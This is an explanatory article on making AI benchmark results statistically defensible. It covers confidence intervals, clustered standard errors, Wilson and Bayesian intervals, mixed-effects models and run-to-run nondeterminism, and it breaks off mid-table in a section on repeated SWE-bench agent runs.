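# Statistical defensibility: publishing AI evaluation results that withstand hostile review

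## What does it take for an evaluation result to survive a sceptical reviewer?

An AI evaluation gives an AI system a set of tasks and scores what the system does. A task can be an exam question, a bug in a real piece of software or a request that the system ought to refuse. A benchmark is a set of tasks published with its scoring rule so that others can reuse it. Companies quote benchmark scores in release announcements and in system cards, the technical reports that describe a new model's abilities and safety testing. The EU AI Act calls for risk assessments based on "appropriate technical tools and benchmarks", according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025).

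Benchmark scores affected AI funding long before language models existed. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how a 1987 speech benchmark from DARPA, the US military's research agency, showed that the best AI systems did no better than simple statistical methods. That result contributed to 25 years of thin funding, until ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, revived interest in 2012. Because scores can affect funding, people argue about them. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) surveys around 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 whose main subject is the limitations of current benchmarking.

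Take two invented models, A and B. An evaluator gives both the same 500 tasks, and each model attempts every task once. A solves 310 (62%) and B solves 290 (58%). Task by task, the results look like this:

| | B solves it | B fails it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solves it | 240 | 70 | 310 |
| A fails it | 50 | 140 | 190 |
| Total | 290 | 210 | 500 |

The evaluator announces that A is the better model. B's developer disagrees.

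A result is statistically defensible when the published evidence lets a hostile but competent reader rule out the rival explanations for it. Such a reader would like the result to be wrong but drops an objection once the evidence answers it. The evidence must be published because outside readers can't use error bars that a company keeps to itself. For example, in *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025), a blog post on why AI companies rarely print uncertainty intervals, OpenAI employee Ted Sanders explains that the company does "of course measure error bars" internally.

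No standards body, journal or regulator has codified statistical defensibility under that name. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes a field that has the statistical tools but no cohesive framework for using them. The nearest official wording is general. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation and industry department (ISED), asks evaluators to report uncertainty, limitations and potential sources of error. The practices that make a result defensible are ordinary. Bean recalls in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* that an academic reviewer described his team's advice to benchmark builders as, in some sense, "well-known practices for writing a valid scientific paper".

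### The rival explanations

B's developer has six things to say against the announcement, and so does anyone else who wants to sink an evaluation result.

1. Chance produced the difference. With 500 other tasks of the same kind, or the same tasks on another day, B might have come out ahead. Published margins are often small enough to make this a live worry. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) collects the margins that nine papers reported for methods of automatically improving AI agents, and the median is 3.4 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size (statisticians call this chance the study's power), researchers would need 5 independent runs per method on one benchmark and 23 on another.

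2. The comparison was unfair. Perhaps A had more attempts or a prompt written with A in mind, or the evaluator copied B's score from someone else's report. Copying is risky. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, audited the public record of evaluation results and found 181 groups of results that came from more than one organisation. In 94 of them the scores diverged by more than the audit's 5% threshold. The threshold takes no account of sampling noise, so chance explains part of that disagreement.

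3. The setup made the number. Identical treatment of both models is still a choice of treatment, and another choice might have closed the gap or reversed it. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes a score as a function of the model, the benchmark and its version, the prompting or agent protocol, the computing budget for answering, the scoring procedure and the date. Epoch AI, an independent research group, ran one evaluation 16 times, got a mean of 0.55 ± 0.03 where others had published different figures, and put the discrepancy down to settings. It could not say which settings, because those who run benchmarks often leave out the prompt and the temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is).

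4. The grader made the number. Somebody or something decided that A had solved 310 tasks. If that was a model judge, an AI model that grades another model's output, its habits may have favoured A. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, demonstrates the danger with a real model judge that had passed a check for "substantial agreement" with human raters. Its raw scores yielded a finding that looked very significant and was false.

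5. The evaluator picked this result out of many. There may have been ten benchmarks, or ten prompts, and nine unpublished answers. Baack et al. (2026) consider it unlikely that the benchmarks in system cards and press releases reflect a company's full internal suite; they call them a curated subset.

6. The claim goes further than the data. The evaluator tested 500 tasks of one kind and announced a better model. The Oxford Internet Institute gives the example of a model that does well on multiple-choice questions from medical exams, after which people credit it with a doctor's expertise.

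Reviewers tend to raise objections in roughly this order: chance, the setup or the grader, selection, and breadth. Anyone with two percentages and a task count can ask whether the difference is due to chance. Questions about the setup or the grader require some knowledge of how the evaluator did the work, and questions about selection concern work the evaluator hasn't shown. The objection about breadth comes last because it can remain after all the others have been answered well.

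### Who the reviewers are

A conference reviewer has little to gain from either result and mostly wants a judgement that will stand up in the written review. Some conferences provide the reviewer's first question by requiring authors to state on a checklist whether they report suitable error bars. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents on scientific machine-learning problems, answered "No" because each agent made only one long run at each task. It reported means and standard deviations over four runs for six of the benchmarks, and argued against reading the results as a leaderboard. That is an honest approach, because a paper that does not rank agents needs less evidence than one that does. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), another agent benchmark, also answered "No".

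A developer whose model scored badly wants readers to discount the result. It knows the model better than the evaluator does and can rerun the tasks with settings that suit the model, so it naturally objects to the setup. A rival laboratory wants its place in the ranking back and will probably first question whether the comparison was fair. Journalists can write one story about a record score and another if the score is later discredited.

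Regulators need decisions that hold up when a company contests them, and they often have to base those decisions on tests they did not run. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people who produce or use evaluations. Every policy participant brought up whether the developer or an independent party had reported a result. Nearly all the technical evaluators were concerned with whether they could rerun the test.

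Outside academics also review company reports, and their objections need not involve arithmetic. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results, which depended on internal testing frameworks, very large amounts of computing power or configurations that Anthropic does not offer to the public. The reviewers also objected that the card reported declines in safety under a reassuring headline. They found similar practices in the OpenAI and Google documents they read, and rated Anthropic's disclosure better on some points.

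### What the statistical terms mean

The evaluator announced a score of 62% for A without specifying the estimand, which is the quantity the score is meant to estimate. Until that is specified, no one can say how uncertain the score is. If the claim is only that A solved 310 of these 500 tasks on this run (one pass through the whole set), the score is exact, apart from any grading mistakes, and needs no error bar. If the claim is about how often A would solve these same tasks over many attempts, the score includes run-to-run noise, because a model can answer the same task differently the next time.

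A claim about all tasks of this kind is also subject to task-sampling noise, the uncertainty that comes from which tasks happened to be included. As Bean, Kearns and colleagues observe in *Measuring what Matters* (2025), benchmark tasks are in effect a sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. But only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used random sampling for even part of the task set. For most of the rest, generalising to all such tasks requires assuming that the chosen tasks behave like a random sample.

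An error bar may cover one kind of noise and miss another. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study of automated auditing of scientific code and results, computes its intervals by resampling the benchmark's problems. It states that this captures which tasks the benchmark happens to contain, but not how far a fresh batch of model calls would move the numbers. The sample size can also be unclear. In *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations*, Sanders gives the example of a science test with 150 questions on three topics, which one model answers ten times each. That makes 1,500 answers, but nobody should treat them as independent pieces of evidence.

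The standard error is the typical distance, due to chance, between an estimate and the quantity it estimates. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that if researchers repeated a study many times in the same way, about 95% of their 95% confidence intervals would contain the true value. The 95% therefore describes the method used to build the intervals, not any single interval. How often a method's intervals actually contain the true value is called its coverage, which can fall short of 95%.

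Charts often show error bars of one standard error on each side of the score. Arawjo, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, points out that such a bar captures the true value only about 68% of the time, while readers assume it almost always does. A 95% confidence interval is roughly twice as wide.

Of the 120 tasks that only one model solved, model A solved 70 and model B solved 50. If the two models were equally good, each of those tasks would be as likely to go to one as to the other. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as lopsided as 70 to 50. A small p-value makes chance a poor explanation of the gap, but it is not the probability that the models are equal, and a large p-value does not show that they are. Intervals call for the same restraint. When an interval for a difference contains zero, *What Moves the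 Ceiling on Automated Audit* reports it as "one that does not exclude zero, and nothing more".

All these terms describe noise, which pushes scores up or down at random and shrinks as the evaluator adds tasks and repeated runs. Systematic error pushes scores in one direction, and adding tasks or runs does not reduce it. Suppose the scoring program rejects correct answers in an unexpected format, and B uses that format more often than A. Going from 500 tasks to 5,000 would then narrow the interval around the wrong gap. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents on 41 items, treats the two kinds of error separately. It does not rank laboratories, because nearly every ordering of them in its main comparison fell within sampling noise, and it includes a warning that its intervals omit the uncertainty from grading.

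### Defensible, true and important

A defensible result can still be false. A valid 95% confidence interval method misses the true value in one repetition out of twenty on average, and the evaluator cannot tell which one. Conversely, an evaluator who claims that model A is better than model B and publishes only their two percentages may be right, but has given readers no reason to believe it.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability it is supposed to measure, and measuring the score more precisely does not improve it. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. The question setters chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on them would not predict how it does with larger numbers, where language models struggle. Even if an evaluator measured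 that score to a tenth of a point and could defend it against every objection about chance or grading, it would still be poor evidence about arithmetic.

### What people publish now

Most published benchmarks come without even a check on whether their results could be due to chance. The best count comes from the same review by Bean and colleagues, which found that 16.0% of 445 papers, or about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review started from 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 in the proceedings of six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. A keyword search for benchmarks and language models narrowed these to 2,189, GPT-4o mini screened out those that did not fit, and 29 expert reviewers went through the remaining 522 by hand and kept 445.

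People usually retell this figure as the share of papers that ran a statistical test, and in one place the paper itself does too. The results section counts papers that did either thing, so the share that ran a test may be lower. Coding error is a worry, but sampling noise hardly is, because the team set out to read every paper that qualified. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged .524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That average covers 30 questions, many of them harder to judge than whether a paper contains an error bar, but it is still a reason to say "about one in six" rather than quote a decimal. The review also excludes whatever companies publish outside peer review.

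Nobody seems to have made an equivalent count of confidence intervals in company reports, including the system cards of 2026. The closest evidence is Arawjo's impression of recent company charts, given in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. He finds that error bars have become more common, but that nearly all of them show standard errors and most lack a clear label. The only report he had come across that used 95% intervals for its error bars was from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete.

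Confidence intervals alone would do little to satisfy a sceptical reviewer. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checks three company reports against STREAM, a list of reporting criteria for chemical and biological evaluations. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave labelled confidence intervals for a virology test, but it met, fully or in part, at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria on any evaluation. Anthropic's report on Opus 4 met as many as 11 of 23.

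The other five charges also mostly go unanswered, because the public record lacks the details a reviewer would need to check them. Reuel and colleagues gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting for rerunning the test was missing. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. On the 180 pairs that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings and the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them. The audit drew on leaderboards, evaluation software and community contributions, so it may have missed settings that a developer gave only in the text of a report.

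## How uncertain is a single score?

B's developer could question A's 62% before arguing about the gap between the two models. Some decisions depend on a single score. Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that can solve 60% of tasks of this kind. A solved 62%, but another 500 tasks of the same kind might have put it at 59%. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar threshold of 25%. Few people would treat a score of 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as risky, and nobody can settle such close cases from the percentage alone.

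### From a pass rate to an interval

Score each task 1 if A solves it and 0 if it fails, and let p be A's success rate over all tasks of the kind. With probability p a score lies 1 − p above that average, and with probability 1 − p it lies p below it. The average squared distance, which statisticians call the variance, is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). When n scores are independent their variances add up, so the number of solved tasks has variance np(1 − p). The pass rate is that number divided by n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n². That leaves p(1 − p)/n, and its square root is the standard error:

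SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Since p is unknown, the evaluator substitutes the observed pass rate. For A, this gives a standard error of √(0.62 × 0.38/500) = 0.0217, or 2.17 percentage points.

We can turn a standard error into a 95% interval because of the central limit theorem: the average of many independent scores roughly follows a bell curve, even when each score can only be 0 or 1. On a bell curve, 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. A's standard error is 2.17 points, so its 95% interval is 62% plus or minus 4.3 points (1.96 × 2.17), or 57.7% to 66.3%, which includes the company's 60% threshold.

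Because the margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many tasks. The evaluator would need 2,000 tasks to bring the margin down to 2.1 points, and with 125 tasks it would be 8.5.

All of this is in introductory statistics textbooks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), by Miller of Anthropic, was the first full account of how to apply it to language-model evaluations. The paper treats an evaluation as an experiment and covers the standard error of a score, a version of it for related tasks, the gain from repeated answers, the task-by-task comparison of two models, and the number of tasks needed to detect a given gap. *Not All Claims are Created Equal* (2019), a guide for language-processing researchers, had already given part of this advice by matching common metrics to suitable tests and statistical models.

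The formula above applies only to pass/fail scores. When a task can earn partial credit, the evaluator should divide the standard deviation of the task scores by √n. Miller found that Meta's Llama 3 technical report had used the pass/fail formula for every score, including fractional ones, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

### These tasks, or all such tasks?

The derivation requires each task to be an independent draw from the pool whose average is p. Miller explicitly assumes that the questions came at random from a "(hypothetical, infinite, unseen) super-population".

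A hostile reader will object that nobody drew the tasks that way. Benchmark authors collect the tasks they can find and keep the ones they can grade.

For most benchmarks the objection is correct, as the review by Bean and colleagues showed, and adding tasks does not fix the problem. Suppose a benchmark includes only tasks with short answers that a program can check, and A is better at those than at open-ended ones. A's success rate over all tasks of the kind could then be 50%, which is outside the interval from 57.7% to 66.3%. The margin of 4.3 points covers only the uncertainty that would remain if the tasks had been drawn at random. Evaluators who control the supply of tasks can draw them at random, for example by writing 5,000 tasks and letting a random number generator pick 500. Other evaluators have to describe how they chose the tasks and state that they are assuming the tasks behave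 like a random sample, or make a narrower claim.

The narrower claim is about how often A solves these 500 tasks. Miller's framework shows what changes. He splits the score on each task into the model's average on that task over many attempts, x, and the luck of the particular attempt. The variance of the overall score then has two parts:

variance of the score = (variance of x across tasks + average variance due to luck)/n

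The first part is task-sampling noise and the second is run-to-run noise. Only the second applies to a claim about these 500 tasks.

The margin for the narrow claim, which covers only these tasks, depends on how consistent the model is. If A solves the same 310 tasks on every attempt and fails the other 190 every time, its success rate on these tasks is exactly 62% and the margin is zero. If A has a 62% chance of solving each task on any attempt, the full 4.3 points apply even to the narrow claim. Miller works through a case in between, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks. Luck then accounts for two thirds of the variance, and the margin for the narrow claim is about 18% smaller than for the broad one. The evaluator needs repeated attempts at each task to tell which case applies to A.

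*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) brings the distinction into official guidance. The report, AI 800-3 from the US standards agency NIST, uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on the fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" for performance across the wider universe of similar questions.

The distinction between benchmark and generalized accuracy sharpens Miller's framework, which targets the wider universe of questions from the start. According to NIST's announcement, *New Report*, the usual interval around a simple average is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. The announcement gives the example of GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions on which two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An evaluator who finds this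 may write that one model beat the other on GPQA-Diamond, but not that it is better at questions of that kind.

### What the mixed-effects model adds

Keller and colleagues also propose a different way to estimate generalized accuracy, using a generalized linear mixed model. Other sciences have long used such models, but AI evaluators rarely do.

A success rate cannot go below 0 or above 1, which makes it awkward to add and subtract effects. The mixed model therefore works with the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value. In the simplest version:

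log-odds that a model solves a question = the model's ability − the question's difficulty

A model with ability 0.5 solves a question of difficulty 0 about 62% of the time and a question of difficulty 1 about 38%.

The analyst then treats the difficulties as draws from a bell curve whose spread is unknown. Statisticians call quantities treated this way random effects. They call quantities estimated one by one, such as each model's ability, fixed effects. Mixed-effects models are so named because they combine the two. *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation*, an article about defence testing, describes the same idea for equipment whose performance varies from day to day. Each test day gets its own deviation from the overall average, and the results can still generalise beyond the few days tested.

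Next, the analyst fits the model to every answer from every AI system at once. This gives estimates of each system's ability, each question's difficulty and the spread of the difficulties. The analyst then estimates a system's generalized accuracy by averaging its predicted success over the whole curve of difficulties, which includes questions nobody has written.

NIST compared methods for estimating generalized accuracy on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave nearly the same estimates but intervals of different widths. The simple average gave the widest intervals, a method that uses several trials per question gave narrower ones, and the mixed model gave the narrowest.

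The mixed model's extra precision depends on extra assumptions, such as that question difficulties follow a bell curve. NIST claims the advantage only for models that are "well specified". An analyst can check some of the assumptions against the data, but the objection about random draws still applies, because the mixed model also treats the questions as a sample from a wider pool. If a finding appears with the mixed model but not with the simple average, a sceptical reviewer will question the assumptions, so publishing both intervals is wise.

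The mixed model also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST illustrates this with two question sets from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, "Penguins in a Table" (word problems about small tables) and "Formal Fallacies" (logical arguments to judge). The models averaged roughly 83% on both. On the penguin problems, they were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same question, but their success varied more from question to question. More attempts per question would therefore improve precision more on the fallacies, and more questions would improve it more on the penguins.

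The estimated difficulties are also useful for checking the difficulty labels that question writers assign. On GPQA-Diamond, the two were only weakly related. Models and people may find different questions hard, or the labels may be wrong. An evaluator who reports a separate score for the "hard" questions should know which explanation is right.

### Tasks that come in groups

Questions can fail to be independent even when they are selected fairly. Reading-comprehension benchmarks ask several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. MGSM, a mathematics benchmark, repeats the same questions in many languages, so counting each translation as independent overstates the amount of evidence.

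The remedy is the clustered standard error, which Miller took over from the social sciences. For each pair of questions in the same group, the analyst multiplies one question's distance from the overall average by the other's. If the model tends to do well or badly on whole groups, these products are mostly positive. The analyst adds them up, divides by n² and adds the result to the ordinary variance:

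clustered SE = √(SE² + sum of the products/n²)

Miller calculated both standard errors, in points on each benchmark's scale, for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. Two of them, DROP and RACE-H, test reading comprehension.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Simple SE | Clustered SE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
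| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of questions, so a ratio of 3.05 means that DROP's 9,622 questions carried about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. RACE-H has about three questions per passage, compared with sixteen in DROP, and grouping barely changed its standard error. From these results, Miller judged that the Llama 3 report's intervals for reading comprehension were probably too narrow.

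The same could happen to A. Suppose its 500 tasks are software bugs from 50 projects, ten from each. If every group has m tasks and scores within a group have correlation r, the formula multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)r. A modest correlation of 0.2 multiplies the variance by 2.8 and widens A's margin from 4.3 points to 7.1. If A either solved or failed all ten bugs in each project, the margin would be 13.5 points, the same as for 50 tasks.

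Choosing how to group tasks is a judgement that a critic can dispute. Tasks may share a project, an author or a template, and each grouping may give a different standard error. The right groups are the things the benchmark's designers picked independently of one another. If they picked projects first and then took ten bugs from each, the project is the right group. Miller suggests reporting the number of groups beside the number of questions. If the evaluator also publishes each task's group, a critic can redo the calculation.

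### Where the usual formula fails

Miller recommends using the central limit theorem for evaluations with "a large number of questions", but gives no cut-off. Many evaluations aren't large. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) lists examples in use at the time: 75 machine-learning competitions in MLE-bench, 15 problems in an AIME mathematics paper, and about 300 problems in FrontierMath, spread over 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. Scores for individual categories of a large benchmark also rest on small numbers of questions.

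If a model solves 20 tasks out of 20, its observed pass rate is 1, so the standard error is √(1 × 0/20) = 0. The 95% interval then runs from 100% to 100%, which, taken literally, means that the model can never fail. If the model solves 19 out of 20, the interval extends past 104%, an impossible pass rate. Bowyer and colleagues found both problems in real results from a 20-question tool-use benchmark.

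These problems arise because the evaluator estimates the standard error from the same data as the score, so a lucky score near 100% comes with a standard error that is too small. Suppose the model's true success rate is 90%. It will solve all 20 tasks about 12% of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). Each time it does, the interval has zero width and misses the true rate, so in this case the supposed 95% interval covers the true rate at most 88% of the time.

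Bowyer and colleagues measured the coverage by simulation. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 artificial sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 tasks), making 80,000 sets in all. They built several kinds of interval on every set, at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, and counted how often each kind contained the true rate. They repeated the experiment five times with different random seeds.

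Even with 100 tasks, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, so it missed 1.5 times as often as it should. It did worse with fewer tasks. On small sets, intervals based on clustered standard errors or the bootstrap also contained the true rate too rarely. The bootstrap draws new sets of results at random from the observed ones and measures how much the score varies between them. When the score is 20 out of 20, every new set also contains 20 successes, so the bootstrap measures no variation.

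The Wilson interval performed well. It starts from the same formula but works out the standard error at each candidate success rate instead of at the observed score. A candidate rate p stays in the interval if the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors of it. For 20 out of 20 the condition is

1 − p ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/20)

and solving it gives p ≥ 20/(20 + 1.96²), or 83.9%. The interval therefore runs from about 84% to 100%, a sensible summary of 20 successes. For A, with 310 out of 500, the Wilson interval runs from 57.7% to 66.1%, almost the same as before. The correction matters when there are few tasks or when the score is close to 0% or 100%.

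Bayesian intervals also reached their stated coverage, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulation drew its true success rates evenly between 0 and 1, which is exactly the distribution the Bayesian method assumes. When that assumption is correct, a Bayesian interval has the right coverage on average by construction. The Wilson interval had no such built-in advantage, so its good performance is more persuasive. Bowyer and colleagues addressed this problem with further simulations in which models tended to be good or bad at the tasks, while the method still assumed an even spread. Bayesian coverage generally did not fall below that of the usual interval.

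Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass rate, after testing methods in newer simulations of evaluations with 15 to 100 tasks. The simulations used artificial data and random subsets of real benchmark results. He strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 tasks because he found them overconfident nearly everywhere. His software does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 tasks.

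Bowyer and colleagues deliberately set no number of tasks above which the usual formula is safe, although their paper's full title includes the phrase "few hundred". Evaluators don't need such a threshold, because the Wilson interval performs no worse than the usual formula on large sets and takes one line of code.

### Bayesian models and the argument about priors

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each possible success rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. The simplest choice is the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. With this prior, the updated plausibility follows a Beta distribution, a standard curve on the range from 0 to 1, with parameters 1 + successes and 1 + failures. The mean of this distribution equals the success rate calculated after adding one success and one failure to the results.

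For 20 out of 20, the middle 95% of this curve runs from 83.9% to 99.9%, and the lower end matches Wilson's to one decimal place. Unlike Wilson's interval, this one can be read as having a 95% probability of containing the true rate, given the prior. Many people misread ordinary confidence intervals this way.

For a single pass rate on independent tasks, Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods work about equally well. Bayesian models are more useful when the data have a complicated structure. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that accounted for clustering reached the right coverage for clustered tasks at every size tested. They knew of no ready-made non-Bayesian method for such tasks.

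HiBayES, the framework from Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, extends the approach to several levels at once: attempts within tasks, tasks within categories, and categories within broader domains. It uses log-odds, like NIST's mixed model, and adds priors at each level. Each category gets its own success rate, but the rates come from a common distribution that the analyst estimates at the same time. The estimate for a category with few tasks therefore moves towards the average of the other categories, while the estimate for one with thousands of tasks hardly changes. This effect, called partial pooling, makes estimates for small categories less erratic, but it also pulls the estimate for a category that really is unusual towards the rest.

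Some statisticians think evaluators should have used models of this kind from the start. *Analyzing LLM Evaluations*, a talk about these models, describes Miller's paper as "not wrong statistically, but very myopic". Luettgau and colleagues object that Miller's methods need more data than costly agent evaluations can supply. They also say that HiBayES corrects overconfidence, but their evidence for that claim is weaker.

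In the first example in HiBayES, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answers 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Its estimated success rate is 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). With this many questions, the usual formula gives practically the same 95% intervals, 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%. Luettgau and colleagues remark that the conventional error bars are much narrower, but those bars show only one standard error on each side.

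In the example, pooling all the answers gives an overall score of about 78%, because reasoning questions outnumber coding questions by more than five to one. HiBayES puts overall performance halfway between the two domains, which is a different estimand because it gives them equal weight. An evaluator could also estimate the same quantity by averaging the two domain scores. Whatever the statistical method, a critic can fairly ask which weighting the evaluator intended.

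A critic can also attack the prior. If an analyst believes that the model with 20 successes out of 20 is probably about as good as its predecessor, which solved 60%, and gives that belief the weight of ten tasks, the lower end of the interval drops from 84% to about 73% on the same data. With 500 tasks, the same prior would move A's estimate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The objection is therefore strongest for small task sets, where people most want Bayesian methods.

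The same applies to HiBayES. The prior in its coding and reasoning example implies that domains typically differ from their common average by 0.1 or less in log-odds, which is two or three percentage points. The two domains were actually 37 points apart, and there were thousands of answers, enough to override the prior. With 20 questions in each domain, the prior would have pulled the two estimates close together, and a developer whose model excels at reasoning would have good grounds to complain.

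Luettgau and colleagues reply that an explicit prior is open to scrutiny, and that a uniform prior is not neutral either. It treats a strong model as equally likely to score 5% or 95% on an easy test, which nobody really believes. They recommend using mildly informative priors and, before the analysis, simulating scores from the prior alone to see whether they look plausible. Bowyer and colleagues prefer uniform priors, so that the benchmark results alone determine the error bars. They accept that prior knowledge can narrow an interval, but warn that such knowledge is often unreliable and can introduce bias.

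Bowyer and colleagues have the better argument when a result has to withstand hostile review, because tighter intervals are of little use if readers can attribute them to the analyst's beliefs. For a single pass rate on independent tasks, the evaluator can use a Wilson interval, which involves no prior. If groups or small categories make a Bayesian model worthwhile, the evaluator can fix the prior before seeing the results, publish the justification for it, and also report the results under a few other priors, including one a sceptic would choose.

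## What does a single run hide?

Model A solved 310 of the 500 tasks on its only run. On another run with the same tasks and settings, it might have solved 304 or 317. Readers can't tell from the published 62% how large this variation is, because the model attempted each task only once and a second attempt might have ended differently on an unknown number of them.

### Why the same system gives different answers

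A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, so in theory the same prompt always produces the same text.

In practice it often doesn't. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

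*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, shows that the order varies mostly because of changes in batch size. A batch is the group of requests from different users that a server processes together, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. A busy server forms larger batches, and no user controls how busy the server is. Many engineers instead assume that the order varies because the parallel cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish their work unpredictably, but repeating one matrix multiplication on a GPU gives exactly the same result every time.

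Thinking Machines gave an open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 outputs were identical. In a separate speed test, the fix increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

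Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how rounding affects benchmark scores. They ran four small open models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With the common 16-bit number format BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the 12 combinations. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. Much of the difference comes from test length, since a few changed answers move the score of a short test much more. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation fell to 0 on AIME and 0.12 points on MATH500.

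Rounding matters most where two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one setup. In another, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the model wrote a different word and continued from there. They often found such near-ties in reasoning models, whose long outputs also create many chances to diverge.

Evaluators who run a model on their own hardware can use 32-bit arithmetic or calculations that do not depend on the batch, but those who test a commercial model over the internet have to accept how the provider's servers run it.

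### How a small difference grows

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line and reading the results before continuing. Each token depends on everything before it, so one changed word can lead to a different command, a different result and eventually a different solution.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) traces one such case. The agent had to change how the web framework Django handles pages of results. In two attempts at temperature 0, the first 93 tokens of the model's reasoning were identical. At token 94, the model planned to "search for" the relevant code in one attempt and to "check" the source in the other. In the first attempt, the agent then searched a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and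 succeeded.

Repeated attempts usually diverge early. For one of the agents Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the median position of the first difference was token 5 at the normal temperature and token 56 at temperature 0, in records many more tokens long. They expect longer tasks to be noisier for this reason, which is plausible, but they did not vary task length to test it.

### Ten runs of the same agents

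Their main experiment measures how far these differences move a score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues from GitHub, where automated tests decide whether the agent's fix works. The researchers tested three open models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B with extra training for agentic coding) and Devstral-2. They ran each in two harnesses, the software that prompts a model and gives it tools. These were nano-agent, their own minimal harness, and R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE's developers had used in training. They ran each pairing at the temperature the model's makers suggest and at temperature 0, for a total of 12 configurations. Ten runs of each configuration over the 500 tasks produced 60,000 attempts.

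The table shows the mean score over ten runs and the standard deviation between runs, in percentage points.

| Model | Harness | Mean, suggested temperature | SD | Mean, temperature 0 | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 | 0.7 | 16.4 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 | 1.4 | 22.3 | 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 1.0 |
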